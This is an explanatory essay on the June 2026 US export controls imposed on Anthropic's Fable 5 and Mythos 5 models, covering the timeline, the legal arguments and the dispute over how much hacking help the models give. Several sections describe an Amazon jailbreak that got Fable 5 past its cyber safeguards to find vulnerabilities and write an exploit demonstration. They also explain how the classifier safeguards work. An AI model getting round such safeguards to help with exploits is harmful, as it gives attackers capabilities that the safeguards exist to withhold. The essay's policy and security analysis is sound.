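# Should AI Export Controls Be Loosened for Cyber Defenders or Tightened?

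## The June 2026 order and the two positions

An export control requires a government licence before a listed item, technology or service can go to foreign places or people. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed one on two artificial intelligence models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which the San Francisco company Anthropic had released three days earlier. The underlying system was unusually good at finding flaws in software. Anthropic could not reliably tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes this as the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model, one of the most capable models available.

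The Commerce Department lifted the controls after eighteen days, but the debate over them has continued. Many security professionals argued that the order took a tool away from the people who repair software, while attackers still had others. Officials argued that such a powerful tool must not reach hostile governments.

### Finding flaws, for repair or for attack

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use, such as a web page that lets anyone reset anyone else's password. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses the vulnerability to break into or damage a system. A patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw. Writing an exploit and writing a patch both start with finding the flaw and working out how to trigger it, so a tool that speeds up this step speeds up both.

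Defensive and offensive work also overlap after a flaw is found. A researcher who reports a flaw often attaches a proof of concept, a short piece of code that triggers the flaw to show that it is real. The software's maintainers run the code, write a patch, then run the code again to check that it no longer works. An attacker who obtains the same code can use it as a starting point for an exploit. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that Fable 5's ability to write proofs of concept appeared to be what alarmed the White House.

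Defenders, who range from a bank's security team to the volunteer who maintains a free software library, have a harder job than attackers in one respect. They must patch every machine, while an attacker needs only one unpatched machine. This is why a head start, the time during which defenders have a capability that attackers do not yet have, is important in this debate.

A company that runs a model for the public can't tell defenders from attackers by the wording of their requests alone. A bank and a criminal could both ask the model to "find the security problems in this code."

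### One model in two versions

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was available to everyone and had strong safeguards, meaning the training, filters and monitoring that keep a model from helping with harmful requests. Mythos 5 had its cybersecurity safeguards lifted and went only to selected partners in Project Glasswing. Anthropic had begun that programme in April with an earlier version, Mythos Preview, to let organisations find and fix flaws in important software. Both models were hosted, so customers used them over the internet while Anthropic kept control of the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the system.

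The difference in hacking ability between the public product and the restricted one therefore lay in the safeguards. Anthropic trained the model to decline dangerous requests, kept customers' traffic for 30 days so that staff could look for patterns of misuse, and ran classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch each exchange. When a classifier flagged a request as related to cybersecurity, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered in Fable 5's place. Anthropic tuned the classifiers to block a good deal of harmless work as well, expecting that this would catch more dangerous requests. At launch it reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

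A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) later graded jailbreaks by what they unlock. A minor one gets an answer to a borderline request that was probably harmless anyway, a narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Before the launch, outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty (a scheme that pays people for the weaknesses they find) without producing a universal jailbreak, though the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic said at launch that it probably could not prevent universal jailbreaks altogether. Nobody involved should therefore have been surprised that someone found a jailbreak of some kind, but industry and government had never agreed on how serious one must be before a model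 is taken down.

### From 2 June to 1 July

On 2 June, a week before the launch, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It instructed agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most cyber-capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service, would decide which models were capable enough to be covered. The order also set up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding and patching vulnerabilities, and directed officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including the strongest models where appropriate.

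An earlier draft had given the government a longer window. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the draft's opponents included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, until recently the White House adviser on AI. The signed text also stated that nothing in the section on frontier models authorised mandatory licensing of new models. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department required a licence for two new models. This did not formally contradict the order, because the disclaimer covered only that section and the order left the departments' existing legal powers unchanged. But agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to design the framework, and Fable 5 came out during that period.

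A person close to Anthropic told Freifeld (2026) that the company had tested Fable 5 with government officials beforehand and received their approval to deploy it (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*). Several sources told Fox Business that officials had made clear this release would be the first test case for the new executive order (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

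Then researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. How much this added to what other models could do is disputed. According to Herrera and Nolan, Amazon told Anthropic promptly, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the finding on 11 June during a White House call about something else. Officials referred Jassy to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) instead quotes a person familiar with Amazon's discussions as saying that Amazon was responding to the administration's request for feedback.

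On Friday 12 June Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and others met to discuss the model. The administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the product within 90 minutes. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter barred access to both models for users abroad and for any foreign national anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, since US law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as a "deemed export". By 10 p.m. both models were offline, but Anthropic's other models remained available.

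The company's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday. Herrera and Nolan report that by Tuesday 16 June the talks had reached an impasse, but within days the two sides were working on a deal. On 26 June the administration restored access to Mythos 5 for around 100 organisations, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*. The order had cut off users including the NSA, which had been using the latest Mythos version. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July.

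It came back with an extra classifier, which Anthropic says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, and began drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

### What the security professionals asked for

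Stamos, by then chief product officer at the security company Corridor, organised an open letter to Lutnick and Cairncross, dated Sunday 14 June. Freifeld reported more than 80 signatures that day, Fortune (2026) reported about 100 on 15 June, and SC Media counted 126 a little later. By 16 June there were nearly 150, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The 126 included at least 26 current or former heads of security and 21 chief executives, with signatories from Adobe, Zoom, Google and the security firms Sophos and Veracode, and a former NSA official who had been responsible for the agency's use of AI. Some signatories run companies that sell security products, so they had a commercial interest in the best models as well as professional knowledge of them.

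They argued that Mythos-class models are "quite good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities but "not uniquely good". The jailbreak, they said, had only enabled a review of code for security flaws, which should not count as an offensive capability, and people could get similar results from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, older Claude models, or Kimi 2.7, a Chinese open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). They added that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind the best American ones, and that the Chinese government probably had better models in private. In those circumstances, they wrote, it was dangerous "to pull the best capabilities away from defenders without a good reason".

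They asked the government to lift the directive and commit to a fair process for judging AI risks. *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes their call for an "open, scientific and transparent process." They did not oppose all regulation, but they wanted it to rest on scientific evidence and a democratic process, and to restrict models only as far as public safety required.

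Katie Moussouris, a signatory, told CyberScoop that restricting all foreign sales of Fable 5 was "heavy handed" and "misguided". Her view deserves some weight because she knows how export controls are drafted, having given technical advice on the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which dozens of countries coordinate theirs.

The letter also had critics inside the security field, some of whom disliked the order just as much. Davi Ottenheimer, a security veteran who opposed the controls, complained that some signatories had earlier presented Mythos as a threat and were now playing down its abilities. Zack Korman, co-founder of an AI security startup, said that the letter's statements contradicted each other. If losing these models is a serious blow to defenders, then the models must be uniquely good, and it is harder to maintain that they pose no special danger in the wrong hands. The signatories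 can reply that the models are somewhat better than the alternatives, enough to matter to someone checking millions of lines of code but not enough to transform an attacker's prospects. That position is coherent, but whether it is right depends on how much better the models are, which has to be measured.

Korman also noted that most defenders could not use Mythos anyway, since only Glasswing partners had it. The rest lost access to Fable 5, but its classifiers were already routing many cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, which the order did not affect.

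### The administration's account

Sacks, who co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, gave the fullest public version in a post on 13 June, which Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises. He said that a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had found a way to bypass the guardrails that separate the consumer product from the full cyber abilities of Mythos. Officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or take the model down, and he declined. According to Sacks, the administration then issued the export control "reluctantly" and wanted to lift it once Anthropic fixed the flaw. He added that Anthropic had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon, and argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is serious.

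Sacks said he believed this after talking with people inside and outside government, so his account is second-hand. Lutnick gave a different reason in his letter, citing an unacceptable risk that the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia would use the models or get them through someone else. According to Tom's Hardware, a source also told the news outlet Semafor that the White House acted partly on a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised Chinese access when they discussed the Fable jailbreak.

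The jailbreak may have triggered the order without being the main reason for it. A jailbreak works equally well for American and foreign criminals, so restricting access by nationality is an odd remedy, and Mythos 5 had no cyber safeguards to break. Fear of diversion to foreign intelligence fits a nationality rule much better and explains why the order covered Mythos 5. Herrera and Nolan, drawing partly on the Washington Post, report that the administration had approved 111 organisations for Mythos access, many of them overseas, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic cut that firm off when asked, according to a source close to the company. The Post reports that the NSA was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

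### Anthropic's account

Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. The company said other public models could find the same minor vulnerabilities without a bypass. It argued that if such a finding justified recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, the same standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry.

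Whether Amodei refused to act is still one side's word against the other's. A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" had brought on the controls, and that the company had claimed Amodei was unreachable at a wellness retreat. A source close to Anthropic denied the claim about the retreat and said executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. The source also said the company never refused to fix anything, but had received a demand to pull the model within 90 minutes and no technical details. Sacks's account and the source's could both be honest descriptions of the same phone calls if one side heard "this is not serious enough to withdraw a product" as a refusal.

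Anthropic had also put itself in an awkward position. It had said publicly that models of this class posed significant risks, and it accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases. In *Did Anthropic Ask For This?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that the company asked for exactly this, quoting an essay Amodei had published days earlier in favour of a government power to block dangerous models. The quotation partly undermines that argument, because Amodei wanted the power tied to third-party assessment and protected against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Anthropic complained on 12 June that the order met no such conditions.

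### Doubts about motive and process

Some of the suspicion was political. Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The administration responded by labelling the company a "supply-chain risk" and ordering agencies to stop using its products, and the dispute is still in the courts. CyberScoop's *Lawmakers leery about Trump administration's Anthropic order* reports that Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, pointed to that dispute when he responded to the order. Senator Angus King, an independent, was "a little skeptical" because of the administration's declared hostility to the company. Sacks wrote that anyone who connected the dispute to the order was wrong. Later events are mixed evidence but somewhat support Sacks. The Commerce Department lifted the controls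 once Anthropic had changed its safeguards, and on 26 June OpenAI, which had no such dispute with the administration, also limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models after talks with officials.

Complaints about process won bipartisan support more easily. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick for the legal authority, technical evaluations and criteria behind the decision (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce undersecretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required, S&P Global (2026) reported in July. By 4 August Warner and four Democratic colleagues had acknowledged in a letter that the administration may have been responding to real security concerns, but they objected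 that opaque, case-by-case decisions do harm even when the intervention is justified (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

### Using the strongest models and building them

The word "controls" covers two separate issues. The June order dealt with who may use a finished model that somebody else runs. Other export controls deal with who may obtain the computing power needed to build such a model and run it at scale, meaning advanced chips and the data centres that house them.

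Anthropic could end access to a hosted model within hours and restore it as quickly, but a chip is hard to recover once it has left the country. A ban on use immediately affects everyone who was using the model, including defenders. A limit on chips affects foreign developers first. It affects attackers and defenders later and less directly, through the models those developers can or can't build.

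An expert can therefore consistently want to loosen controls on models and tighten controls on chips, or the reverse. Someone who accepts the open letter's claim that Chinese models are only months behind may conclude that keeping foreigners away from Fable 5 gains little, since they will soon have something similar. The same person may also think that a lead of even a few months is valuable and that the US should extend it by withholding chips. Someone else may think that chip limits mostly push other countries to build their own industry, and still want to restrict the few most dangerous models to vetted users. The demands in the June letter concerned access to two models and how the government judges AI risks, so we can't infer a signatory's view of chip controls from it.

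The questions do overlap in one case, distillation, which is the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A foreign developer who can send enough queries to a hosted model may be able to copy part of its ability with less computing power than the original required. Anthropic had fitted Fable 5 with classifiers meant to prevent this, and it was part of the worry Semafor's source described. To the extent that distillation works, restricting who may use a model also restricts who can build new ones.

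## What an export control on AI can cover

The order of 12 June required a licence to export Fable 5 or Mythos 5. "Exporting" an AI model could mean shipping the chips that run it, handing over the file of weights, letting a foreigner use the model over the internet, or sending that person a single answer from it. US law treats these differently, and much of the legal dispute over the order is about which of them the Commerce Department was trying to control and whether it had the authority to do so.

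### Chips, weights, remote use and outputs

Chips are the simplest case because they are physical goods, and the licence requirement falls on whoever ships them across the border. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It often changes the terms. In January 2026, for example, it stopped presuming that it would refuse applications to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China, and began reviewing applications case by case if they met certain conditions (BIS, 2026). But its power to require a licence for hardware is settled.

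Model weights are a file, and a control on them can stop a developer from sending a copy to a foreign data centre or giving a foreign employee access to it. The control doesn't restrict customers who use the model through a website, because they never receive the file. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) considers weights the cleanest fit for export-control law because they are "the actual technology item itself".

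US regulations briefly listed weights by name. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips and added a control on weights. That control covered only closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. Developers could not store such weights in arms-embargoed countries such as China and Russia. They could export them only to organisations headquartered in a small group of close allies, and only under strict security standards, according to Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025).

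Two days before the rule's main compliance date of 15 May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it planned to rescind the rule and would not enforce it. BIS did not formally delete the weights control until 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The control was therefore still in the regulations, though unenforced, when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, but he did not rely on it.

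A remote user of a hosted model sends prompts and receives answers, but never receives the weights. Government controls on remote use can take effect fastest, because the developer can cut off any user within minutes, but the government's legal authority to impose them is much less certain. For years BIS held that a company exports nothing when it runs software on a US server for foreign users, provided they cannot download it and receive no code, licence key or controlled technology. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this position through several of the bureau's advisory opinions.

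The model's outputs (its answers) do cross the border. A control on them might cover working exploit code but not a summary of a contract. It would affect only people who asked for the controlled material, but the developer would have to recognise that material and block it, which Fable 5's classifiers were already meant to do. Whether current law covers outputs depends on how the word "technology" is read, which is contested.

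### How the 12 June letter worked

BIS usually changes its rules in public, but its regulations also let it write privately to tell one company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter, and the requirement takes effect at once. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that BIS has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, often before imposing a public restriction. BIS had never used one this broadly.

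Lutnick cited two legal provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out:

- **15 CFR 744.22(b)**, part of the Export Administration Regulations. It lets BIS require a licence for any item those regulations cover when there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.
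- **50 USC 4817(b)(1)**, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

The regulation fits the order awkwardly because it concerns the military-intelligence services of a few countries, whereas Lutnick required a licence worldwide. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for a worldwide requirement on that basis. The Commerce Department could reply that a hosted model makes diversion easy, since an intelligence officer can open an account through a company in a friendly country. That would explain a requirement that extends beyond China and Russia, but it is a weaker reason for cutting off Anthropic's own Canadian or British engineers.

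The statute, section 4817, also requires an interagency and public-notice process before the government identifies an emerging technology. In their letter of 18 June, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), the four House members asked whether the Commerce Department had followed that process. Kessler told the committee in July that "is informed" letters do not need the sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that licence applications do, S&P Global reported. That may be true of letters under the regulation, but it does not explain how the department could also use the statute without following the process the statute requires.

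Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before any export "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to a Bloomberg report reprinted as News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The regulations define a foreign person as anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, plus any organisation not incorporated in the United States. A German citizen in Chicago could therefore keep using Fable 5 if she had a green card, but not if she had only a work visa. An American travelling in Paris also lost access, because the order covered destinations as well as people.

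Anthropic could have blocked most foreign locations, since an internet address shows roughly where a user is. But neither an internet address nor a payment card shows citizenship. Anthropic also may never identify some of the people who use Fable 5 through another firm's product, because the firm sends requests on behalf of its staff and clients. Applying for licences would not have solved this quickly for a service with hundreds of millions of users. Lutnick had threatened civil and criminal penalties for violations, so the only safe way to comply that evening was to switch the models off for everyone.

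In the partial reopening on 26 June, Lutnick dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic therefore no longer had to check the nationality of each analyst at a listed organisation. Approving whole organisations suits a restricted model with about a hundred customers, but it could not have restored a public product like Fable 5, which stayed offline until the controls ended.

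In his 30 June letter withdrawing the controls, Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider a licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) objects that he set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. The law firm had a stake because it had sued over the order on behalf of an Anthropic customer, but its description of the terms is specific and nobody has contradicted it.

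### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Under section 734.13(b) of the regulations, releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States is a deemed export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A chip designer who shows controlled blueprints to a visiting Chinese engineer in California has, in law, exported them to China.

BIS explained in a 2016 rule that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that theoretical or potential access is not a release because it reveals none of the underlying technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* applies this reasoning to AI. Someone who prompts a hosted model such as Fable 5 never sees its weights, architecture or source code, so the article calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat the exchange as a release of the model.

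For people abroad, coverage depends on whether anything controlled leaves the country. BIS advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 suggest that nothing does when they use cloud software remotely, since the opinions treat that access as a service if no technology or source code is transferred. The opinions are the bureau's own interpretation of its rules, and it can change that interpretation. But companies had relied on them for more than a decade, and Mayer Brown notes that all three were still on the BIS website after the June order.

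The Commerce Department's best reply is distillation. Anthropic has warned that Chinese developers distil its models, and where they succeed, access transfers much of what a control on weights is meant to protect. In response, the Harvard Law Review essay makes an analogy to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, rather than the source code that people write. Engineers can sometimes work back slowly from object code to an approximation of the source, yet the regulations leave object code out of the definition of a deemed export. If the possibility of recovering source code doesn't make handing over object code an export, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chat session one.

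The analogy is limited because the exclusion applies only inside the United States. Sending object code abroad is an ordinary export, so for foreign locations the argument has to rest on the cloud opinions. The distillation theory proves too little, because copying a model takes a massive number of queries. A rule aimed at that danger would limit bulk use or target suspected laboratories, and would not need to stop a nurse in Manila from asking one question.

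Rozenshtein suggests that export controls could instead apply to a model's outputs. The law defines "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. If software for carrying out cyberattacks is a controlled item, then an answer explaining how to build it might itself be controlled technology, and Anthropic does release its model's answers to users. This approach avoids the problem that the weights never move, but it would justify controlling only particular answers. Rozenshtein argues that to control all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, which the two sides disputed.

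Rozenshtein wrote on 15 June, a day before Bloomberg published the letter. The letter does not help the outputs theory, because Lutnick named the two models, not any category of answer, and identified no controlled item that the answers would help someone build. The Harvard Law Review essay adds that an answer the model has not yet written offers only potential access, and BIS had already said that potential access is not a release.

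Anthropic could also have argued that Fable 5 was already published. The regulations exempt software that is already widely available, and the essay considers this exemption a plausible way out of the controls. This argument is in tension with the claim that users never receive the model, but a lawyer could argue in the alternative that either access transfers nothing or Anthropic had already transferred Fable 5 to the general public. The argument would not apply to Mythos 5, which was available only to selected partners.

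The Treasury Department's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But the emergency-powers statute behind those sanctions bars the government from restricting "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. The statute also has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter.

These arguments suggest that the order had a reasonable legal basis for keeping foreign employees away from the weights, but a weak one for stopping ordinary customers from sending prompts. Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible", though he too thought it far from clear that remote use is an export. The published letter did not strengthen the government's case.

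### Congress and the lawsuit

Many members of Congress seem to have assumed that the Commerce Department lacked this power. On 12 January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. According to BillTrack50's summary, the act would let the department control a foreign person's access to a US-controlled item over a network when that access poses a serious national security risk. Officials could then treat the weights on Anthropic's servers as the item and prompting as remote access to it, and the argument about "release" would matter much less.

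The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, and The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act* lists Senate passage as pending. Critics of the June order cite the bill as evidence that existing law does not cover remote use. This is decent but inconclusive evidence, since legislators sometimes pass a law to settle a doubt about what existing law covers. The senators who introduced a companion bill in December 2025 said only that current law "does not explicitly address" remote access (Office of Sen. McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025)).

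On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued the government in federal court in Washington to strike down the order. It argued, among other things, that the order exceeded the export-control statute. A week later the Commerce Department lifted the controls, and Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The suit therefore ended without a ruling on whether a prompt and its answer can be an export. Kessler nevertheless warned in July that BIS could restrict a model if its developer ignored the executive order's voluntary process, S&P Global reported. The threat may work even without a ruling, because few companies would risk criminal penalties to find out whether BIS has that authority.

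### Four cases

Suppose an Indian citizen on a work visa helps train models at a developer's San Francisco office. If the engineer can open the file of weights, that is probably a release of technology, and so a deemed export to India for which the government can require a licence. If the engineer only types prompts, it is as doubtful as it is for a customer that this counts as a "release". The June order covered both kinds of access. Rozenshtein pointed out that this could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried officials. Two weeks later, an exemption for Anthropic's foreign staff removed that difficulty for Mythos 5.

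When a security analyst at a bank in Toronto asks Fable 5 to find the flaws in some code, the weights stay on Anthropic's servers and only the answer reaches Canada. Under BIS's long-standing view of hosted software, using the model from abroad in this way is not an export, although the June order treated it as one. The government would have a stronger case if the answer contained working attack code, because the outputs theory might then apply. It would still have to identify the controlled item that the code helps someone develop or use.

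Export controls don't cover freely available model weights. Making software available for foreigners to download normally counts as an export, but the rules exempt published material. Even the AI Diffusion Rule covered only closed models. Once thousands of people hold copies of a model, no single company can switch it off, so BIS would have to write to the developer before publication. When the developer is Chinese, as with the Kimi model mentioned in the open letter, BIS has no obvious company to write to.

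If a Chinese firm bought chips for its own office in Kuala Lumpur, the seller would need a licence, because since November 2023 the requirement has followed the location of the buyer's headquarters (Greenberg Traurig, *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*). Renting time on the same chips in a Malaysian company's data centre did not require one, because the chips never went to the Chinese firm and BIS did not treat computing power as an export. Representative Josh Gottheimer complained in June 2026 that adversaries could evade the controls "by simply renting what they can't buy" (IANS, *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act*, 2026). The rule that BIS issued in November narrows this gap through the hardware, where the agency's authority is clearest. It requires a licence for the chips themselves when the exporter knows that a data centre will rent large amounts of computing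 power to Chinese-headquartered companies.

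## What the restricted models add to tools people already have

Capability gain, often called uplift, is what a tool lets a user do beyond what other available tools allow. If a criminal can find a flaw with an ordinary public model, a second model that finds the same flaw adds nothing, even if its output looks alarming. Signers of the open letter thought Mythos-class models gave attackers little uplift, so the order would barely slow attackers down. Officials thought the uplift was large. One told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026) that no other model surpassed the bar Mythos had set, and that anything at that level would have to go through the administration.

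People arguing in June often mixed up three products: Fable 5 as customers received it, Fable 5 after Amazon's jailbreak, and Mythos 5, which had few cyber safeguards. It is hard to judge Mythos 5 from evidence that the jailbreak revealed nothing new, or to judge what a Fable 5 customer could do from Mythos 5's test scores.

The sensible baseline for all three is the best model that anyone could use without vetting. In June, that was GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8 among hosted models and Kimi K2.7 among open-weight ones. The hosted models have safeguards, so an attacker may get less out of them than laboratory tests suggest.

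### Fable 5 with its safeguards working

Anthropic designed Fable 5 to give customers no unusual help with hacking. After the relaunch, it published a list of four categories of request and how its classifiers should treat each. The classifiers should block all "prohibited" work, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a water system, where attackers gain far more than defenders. They should also block "high-risk dual use" work, including exploit development and penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a client's systems), until Anthropic can better check who is asking. They let through some "low-risk dual use" requests and are supposed to allow "benign" ones, such as debugging or repairing a known flaw.

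Anthropic counts a search for vulnerabilities as high risk when other widely available models would miss the flaw, and as low risk when they would catch it. This principle is reasonable but hard to apply, because a classifier has to rate the request before anyone knows what flaw the code contains. Anthropic therefore errs on the side of blocking.

Requests flagged by Fable 5's classifiers go to Opus 4.8, which is public, so Fable 5 adds nothing to the hacking work they catch. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, accepted this reasoning once Fable 5 had its new classifier. Its security chief, Amy Herzog, wrote in *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* that the model gave adversaries no "significant new security capabilities". Amazon sells access to Fable 5 and has invested in Anthropic, but a report by its researchers had also prompted the order.

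Outside tests of the public version fit this picture, though they are weak evidence. Compagna (2026), in *Claude Fable 5*, tried the model on 200 real vulnerability-fixing tasks for the security vendor Endor Labs. It scored 59.8% on whether the code worked and 19.0% on security, which Compagna called average. These tasks tested repair, so the scores don't directly measure the model's ability to attack. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that on Agents' Last Exam, a test of AI agents, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself, while the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that its safeguards sent to Opus 4.8. Public scores for Fable 5 therefore measure the mixture of two models that customers received, not what someone who got past the classifiers would have had.

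Anthropic says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is the company's paraphrase, in a post announcing its settlement with the same department, so it carries less weight than a published evaluation. Kessler, the export-control chief, told Congress in July that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and named CAISI as the body that makes such assessments, S&P Global reported. CAISI may have judged the underlying model dangerous and its safeguards strong, which would be consistent. In that case, the order had more to do with the model's abilities than with the quality of the classifiers.

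### Fable 5 after Amazon's jailbreak

The dispute over Amazon's jailbreak is about whether public tools could already find the vulnerabilities Fable 5 found and write the one exploit demonstration it wrote.

Anthropic reran the work on other models and reports that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 all identified the same vulnerabilities. At least eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration, and every model the company tried succeeded. Because Kimi K2.7 is open-weight, an attacker could have got these results on a private machine without any company monitoring it.

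Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding. The newsletter Resilient Cyber reported that Amazon's tests had found the same behaviour in every frontier model it tried, including GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Amazon's own. Amazon's results would be better evidence than Anthropic's reruns because Amazon raised the alarm, but the newsletter's account is second-hand.

Moussouris, the former Wassenaar adviser, reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and thought she was the only outside expert who had read it. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, published by her company, Luta Security, she writes that the researchers used open-source code with publicly recorded flaws, along with new code in which they had planted flaws. Finding either kind of flaw doesn't show that a model can discover an unknown flaw in real software. The recorded flaws may also have been in the model's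 training data, which would make them easier to spot. She says the researchers then needed several manual steps to turn the output into scripts for testing patches. These scripts may be what Anthropic calls an exploit demonstration, because a script that tests a patch has to try to trigger the flaw.

Moussouris also argued that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour without making the model worse at defence. She was about half right, because Anthropic's new classifier stops the technique but also interferes with ordinary coding. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 later in 2026, it let all users search source code for vulnerabilities, which was the main thing Amazon's technique had unlocked. It already allowed this with another model, Opus 5, and it still blocked riskier work.

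The reruns show that Fable 5 did nothing special on those particular pieces of code, but not what the same technique would have produced on harder code, where weaker models fail. Anthropic's account doesn't mention this limit. A better test would take flaws that only Mythos 5 can otherwise find or exploit, apply the technique to Fable 5, and count how many it finds or exploits. Neither Anthropic nor Moussouris describes such a test. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no "unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", but gives no figures for this.

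By contrast, officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the restricted model's full cyber abilities. Fox Business does not name the other five or report their test results, and Axios says only that at least five other companies had called officials. Moussouris's description of the Amazon report does not support the officials' claim. On the evidence so far, this jailbreak added almost nothing for the tasks Amazon tried, and its benefit for harder tasks is unknown.

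### Mythos 5 with few safeguards

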